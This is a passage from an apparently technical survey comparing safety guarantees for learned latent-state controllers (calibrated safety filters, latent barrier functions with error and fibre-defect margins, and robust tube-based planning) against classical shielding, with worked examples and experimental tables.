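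The planner also chooses its actions by their predicted results, so it may favour hazardous actions that the model predicts are harmless. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave the extension to planned actions for future work. Recalibrating the threshold on hazards recorded while the planner is running would help, but the new threshold changes which actions the agent carries out, and so which hazards it meets next. Adaptive conformal inference does not assume that calibration and later data come from the same distribution, but it limits only the long-run average error rate.

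The encoder and the classifier must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration hazards. Suppose a classifier has memorised the 598 hazards, giving each a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0. The threshold is then 1, and the filter accepts every new hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian avoided this by generating the calibration and test episodes after they had fixed all models and settings.

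The theorem's last premise is that the action starts in a recoverable state, one from which the backup policy reaches safety without a violation. In the maze, the backup policy brakes for ten actions, and safety means that the ball is at rest. If braking works from the current state, it still works after one step of braking, so refusing an action and braking instead keeps the ball recoverable. In all 2,500 runs that the researchers checked, the ball stopped and had no later contact.

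This is much harder to establish for a learned backup policy. The latent filter's safety policy for the simulated car failed from 4% of recoverable starting states, and such failures would add to the hazards that the threshold misses. A backup policy can also fail in a random environment, because the argument holds only if the same action from the same state always has the same result.

### A margin for the model's error

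Barrier functions offer a different guarantee that covers all future steps. Engineers first show that a controller keeps the latent model in a safe region, then work out what this implies for the true system. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which this inference is valid.

Let $B$ be a barrier function of the latent state $x$. In continuous time, the controller has to satisfy

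$$\frac{dB}{dt} \geq -rB$$

in the latent model, where $r$ is a positive constant. The true system moves the latent state somewhat differently. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between the latent state's true velocity and the predicted one, and let $L$ be the greatest steepness of $B$. The true system then satisfies only

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \geq -rB - L\gamma.$$

When $B$ has fallen to $-L\gamma/r$, the right-hand side is zero, so $B$ can't fall further. By the theorem, the true system stays safe if it starts with $B$ at or above $-L\gamma/r$ and no unsafe true state has a latent state in that region. The barrier therefore needs a margin proportional to the model's error.

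Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The filter controls one vehicle, and an unmodelled disturbance can push it towards the other at a speed of up to 1. With $r = 2$ and $L = 1$, the margin is $1/2$, so they set $B$ to the distance minus 5. At a distance of 4.5, $B$ is −0.5, and the filter makes the vehicle retreat at a speed of at least 1 in the model, which is enough to cancel the strongest disturbance. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, but the controlled one still reached its goal without getting closer than 4.5 units to the other.

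The example is simple because Lutkus and colleagues wrote the encoder by hand. It keeps the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading, so the latent state determines the distance exactly. They also learned an encoder for a cart and pole, but that experiment concerned stability rather than safety. They note that their estimates on a grid don't rigorously verify the theorem's conditions, and they leave camera images to future work.

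For a learned model, $\gamma$ is hard to establish because it must cover every state in the region, including states nobody has recorded. The bounds for approximate model-based shielding have a similar problem. *From Points to Sets* (2026) sets its error bound at the 99.5% quantile of measured errors, so about one measured error in 200 is larger. The paper counts only the part of the error that changes each barrier's value, which made the bounds 1.6 to 3.7 times smaller.

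### A margin for what the encoder merges

The theorem by Lutkus and colleagues excludes a latent state if even one unsafe true state maps to it. If this happens for every latent state, no region remains to certify. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian instead measure how much safety can vary within a fibre, the set of true states that map to the same latent state.

Let $h(s)$ measure the safety of the true state $s$, with negative values for violations, and pick one reference state $s_x$ on each fibre. The fibre defect is the largest drop in safety from the reference to any other state on the fibre that the system can reach:

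$$D(x) = \sup_{s \text{ on the fibre of } x} \bigl[h(s_x) - h(s)\bigr].$$

Suppose the barrier satisfies the earlier condition and never exceeds the safety of the reference state, $B(x) \leq h(s_x)$. If $\bar D$ is the largest defect of any reachable fibre, the theorem gives

$$h(s_t) \geq B(x_t) - D(x_t) \geq -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{r} + \bar D\right).$$

The last number is negative, so the theorem alone allows violations of limited size. To rule them out, engineers have to subtract both margins from the barrier and check that a controller can enforce the stricter barrier.

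The paper's simplest example behaves like a heater whose latent state contains the power $p$ but not the temperature $T$. The temperature follows $dT/dt = p - aT$, where $a$ is the cooling rate, and safety is $h = 1 - p - T/2$. The barrier is $B = 1 - p$. With the power fixed at 0.5 and a starting temperature of at most 0.8, the barrier always reads 0.5, whatever the temperature does:

| Cooling rate | Highest temperature | Fibre defect | Lowest true safety |
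|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | approaches 1 | 0.5 | approaches 0 |
| 0.25 | approaches 2 | 1 | approaches −0.5 |
| 0 | no limit | infinite | no limit |

The latent model predicts the power perfectly in every row, so the model-error margin is zero and the danger shows up only in the fibre defect. A filter that doesn't know the current temperature can still allow for the worst one if there is enough cooling, but without cooling no finite margin is enough.

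For linear systems, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove a general version of this under some technical conditions. A finite margin exists if safety doesn't depend on any hidden part of the state that grows by itself. Otherwise, no barrier on the latent state can certify safety. Engineers can check this condition before training a policy, but they need the equations of the true system. In nonlinear systems, a growing hidden quantity can still be acceptable if its effect on safety levels off.

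They estimated both margins for the cart-and-pole encoders. The fibre defect separated the encoders trained to retain the cart's position from the others. The model error was larger on average for the encoders with this training (1.29 compared with 0.96), but the ranges overlapped, so it didn't separate the two groups.

Safety on the track can't exceed 1, so the margins must add up to less than 1 for the bound to leave a region where it could guarantee safety. Without the extra training, a typical encoder had a model-error margin of about 0.20 and a fibre defect of 0.80, which add up to about 1 and leave no such region. With the extra training, the model-error margin rose to about 0.35, but the fibre defect was only 0.03. Among the encoders the researchers compared, the estimated bound left a usable region for 29 of the 30 with the extra training and none of the 29 without it.

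Yet all 59 of these encoders kept the cart on the track in the tests. The bound therefore measures what the method could guarantee, not how often the controller fails. It also depends on $r$. At $r = 1$ instead of 4, only 3 of the 30 better encoders had a usable region. The estimates came from samples of the true state, which a robot with a camera wouldn't have. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian state that the estimates don't certify any encoder.

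### Planning with calibrated errors

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, avoid the worst-case model error by using conformal calibration to estimate how large the errors usually are. Their method plans in four steps:

1. It compares the model's one-step predictions with recorded latent states and uses the errors to set the size of an ellipsoid that should contain the next error with high probability.
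2. A planner chooses a sequence of actions together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from the planned path.
3. The planner computes a tube around the path, containing every latent state the system could reach if each error stays within its ellipsoid.
4. It accepts only plans whose whole tube lies in the region the safety classifier marks as safe and close to the recorded data.

For a plan of $T$ steps with a permitted failure probability $\delta$, each ellipsoid may fail to contain the error with probability $\delta/T$. By the union bound, all $T$ errors stay within their ellipsoids with probability at least $1-\delta$. If they do, then by the theorem the latent states stay inside the tube for the whole plan.

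This conclusion requires the errors in use to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues describe the calibration data as held out, but according to their appendix, they built it from the same expert recordings they used to train the models. If the models were trained on the calibration transitions, the measured errors are probably too small. The theorem also assumes that the feedback rule works for every permitted error. In practice, the planner uses a linear approximation of the model around the path, and the calibrated errors don't include the approximation error.

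The tube contains latent states, so the theorem doesn't establish that the true system is safe. Whether it is safe depends on the classifier, which Nath and colleagues calibrate separately on images of violations. This second calibration limits how often the classifier accepts a random violation from the calibration source, but not how often a planner finds a violation that the classifier misjudges. It also can't correct for a latent state that omits the hazard.

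The tests used three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, another arm had to carry a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. The table shows the share of runs that were safe and the share that also reached the goal.

| Task | Measure | Robust planner | Same constraints, no tube | Latent safety filter | No constraints |
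|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | Safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | Safe and at goal | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | Safe | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| | Safe and at goal | 94% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | Safe | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |
| | Safe and at goal | 89% | 61% | 37% | 54% |

The planner without a tube is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same world model and classifier. Allowing for prediction errors raised the safety rate from 31% to 94% in the cube task. In the rope task, the latent safety filter did worse than no filter, which Nath and colleagues attribute to a safety value that failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. They ran about 35 trials per task, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

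These results are much better than the guarantee. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the calibration level at 0.4. If this is the permitted failure probability for a whole plan, the theorem guarantees that the latent states stay inside the tube in at least 60% of plans. If it applies to each step, the union bound over ten steps gives no guarantee. Either way, the theorem covers one plan of ten steps, while the recorded rope movements last about 80 steps. The planner needed 0.65 seconds per step for the rope. On a real robot, the researchers tested only the version without safety constraints.

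### Comparison with classical shielding

The guarantees differ in both their strength and their premises.

| Method | Guarantee | Main premises |
|---|---|---|
| Classical shield, Alshiekh and colleagues | No violation in any run | The environment conforms to the abstraction |
| Calibrated filter, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian | On average, at most a 2% chance of accepting a hazard | Hazards in use resemble the calibration hazards, and the backup policy recovers |
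| Latent barrier, Lutkus and colleagues | The true system stays safe for ever | Engineers know the largest model error and which latent states no unsafe state shares |
| Barrier with fibre defect, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian | Any violation is limited in size, or impossible with a stricter barrier | Engineers know the largest model error and the largest fibre defect |
| Robust planning, Nath and colleagues | Latent states stay in the tube during one plan with a chosen probability | Errors in use resemble the calibration errors, and the feedback rule works |

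The classical guarantee also depends on a model. It is the strongest in the table because it rests on the strongest assumption, that the abstraction allows for everything the environment might do. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing uncertainty about the transition probabilities. It proves that the shield always permits at least one action and keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen limit. But the result still requires a finite abstraction that represents the environment correctly.

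An engineer can read a handwritten abstraction and check whether a tank could leak faster than the abstraction allows. Nobody can inspect a latent state of 192 numbers this way, so the learned methods rely on measurements instead. Conformal calibration needs the fewest measurements of the true system, only recorded actions and their outcomes. The barrier margins require the true state and a worst case over all reachable states, so they are most useful where engineers already have a simulator.

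The classical guarantee also holds when the agent changes. Alshiekh and colleagues emphasise that their shield depends on the abstraction, the safety requirement and the behaviour it observes, but not on the learning algorithm, so it can protect an agent starting at the first step of training. A calibrated filter protects an agent only after engineers have collected hazards and frozen the classifier. If the agent's policy later changes, the agent may propose different hazards, and the engineers have to recalibrate the filter.
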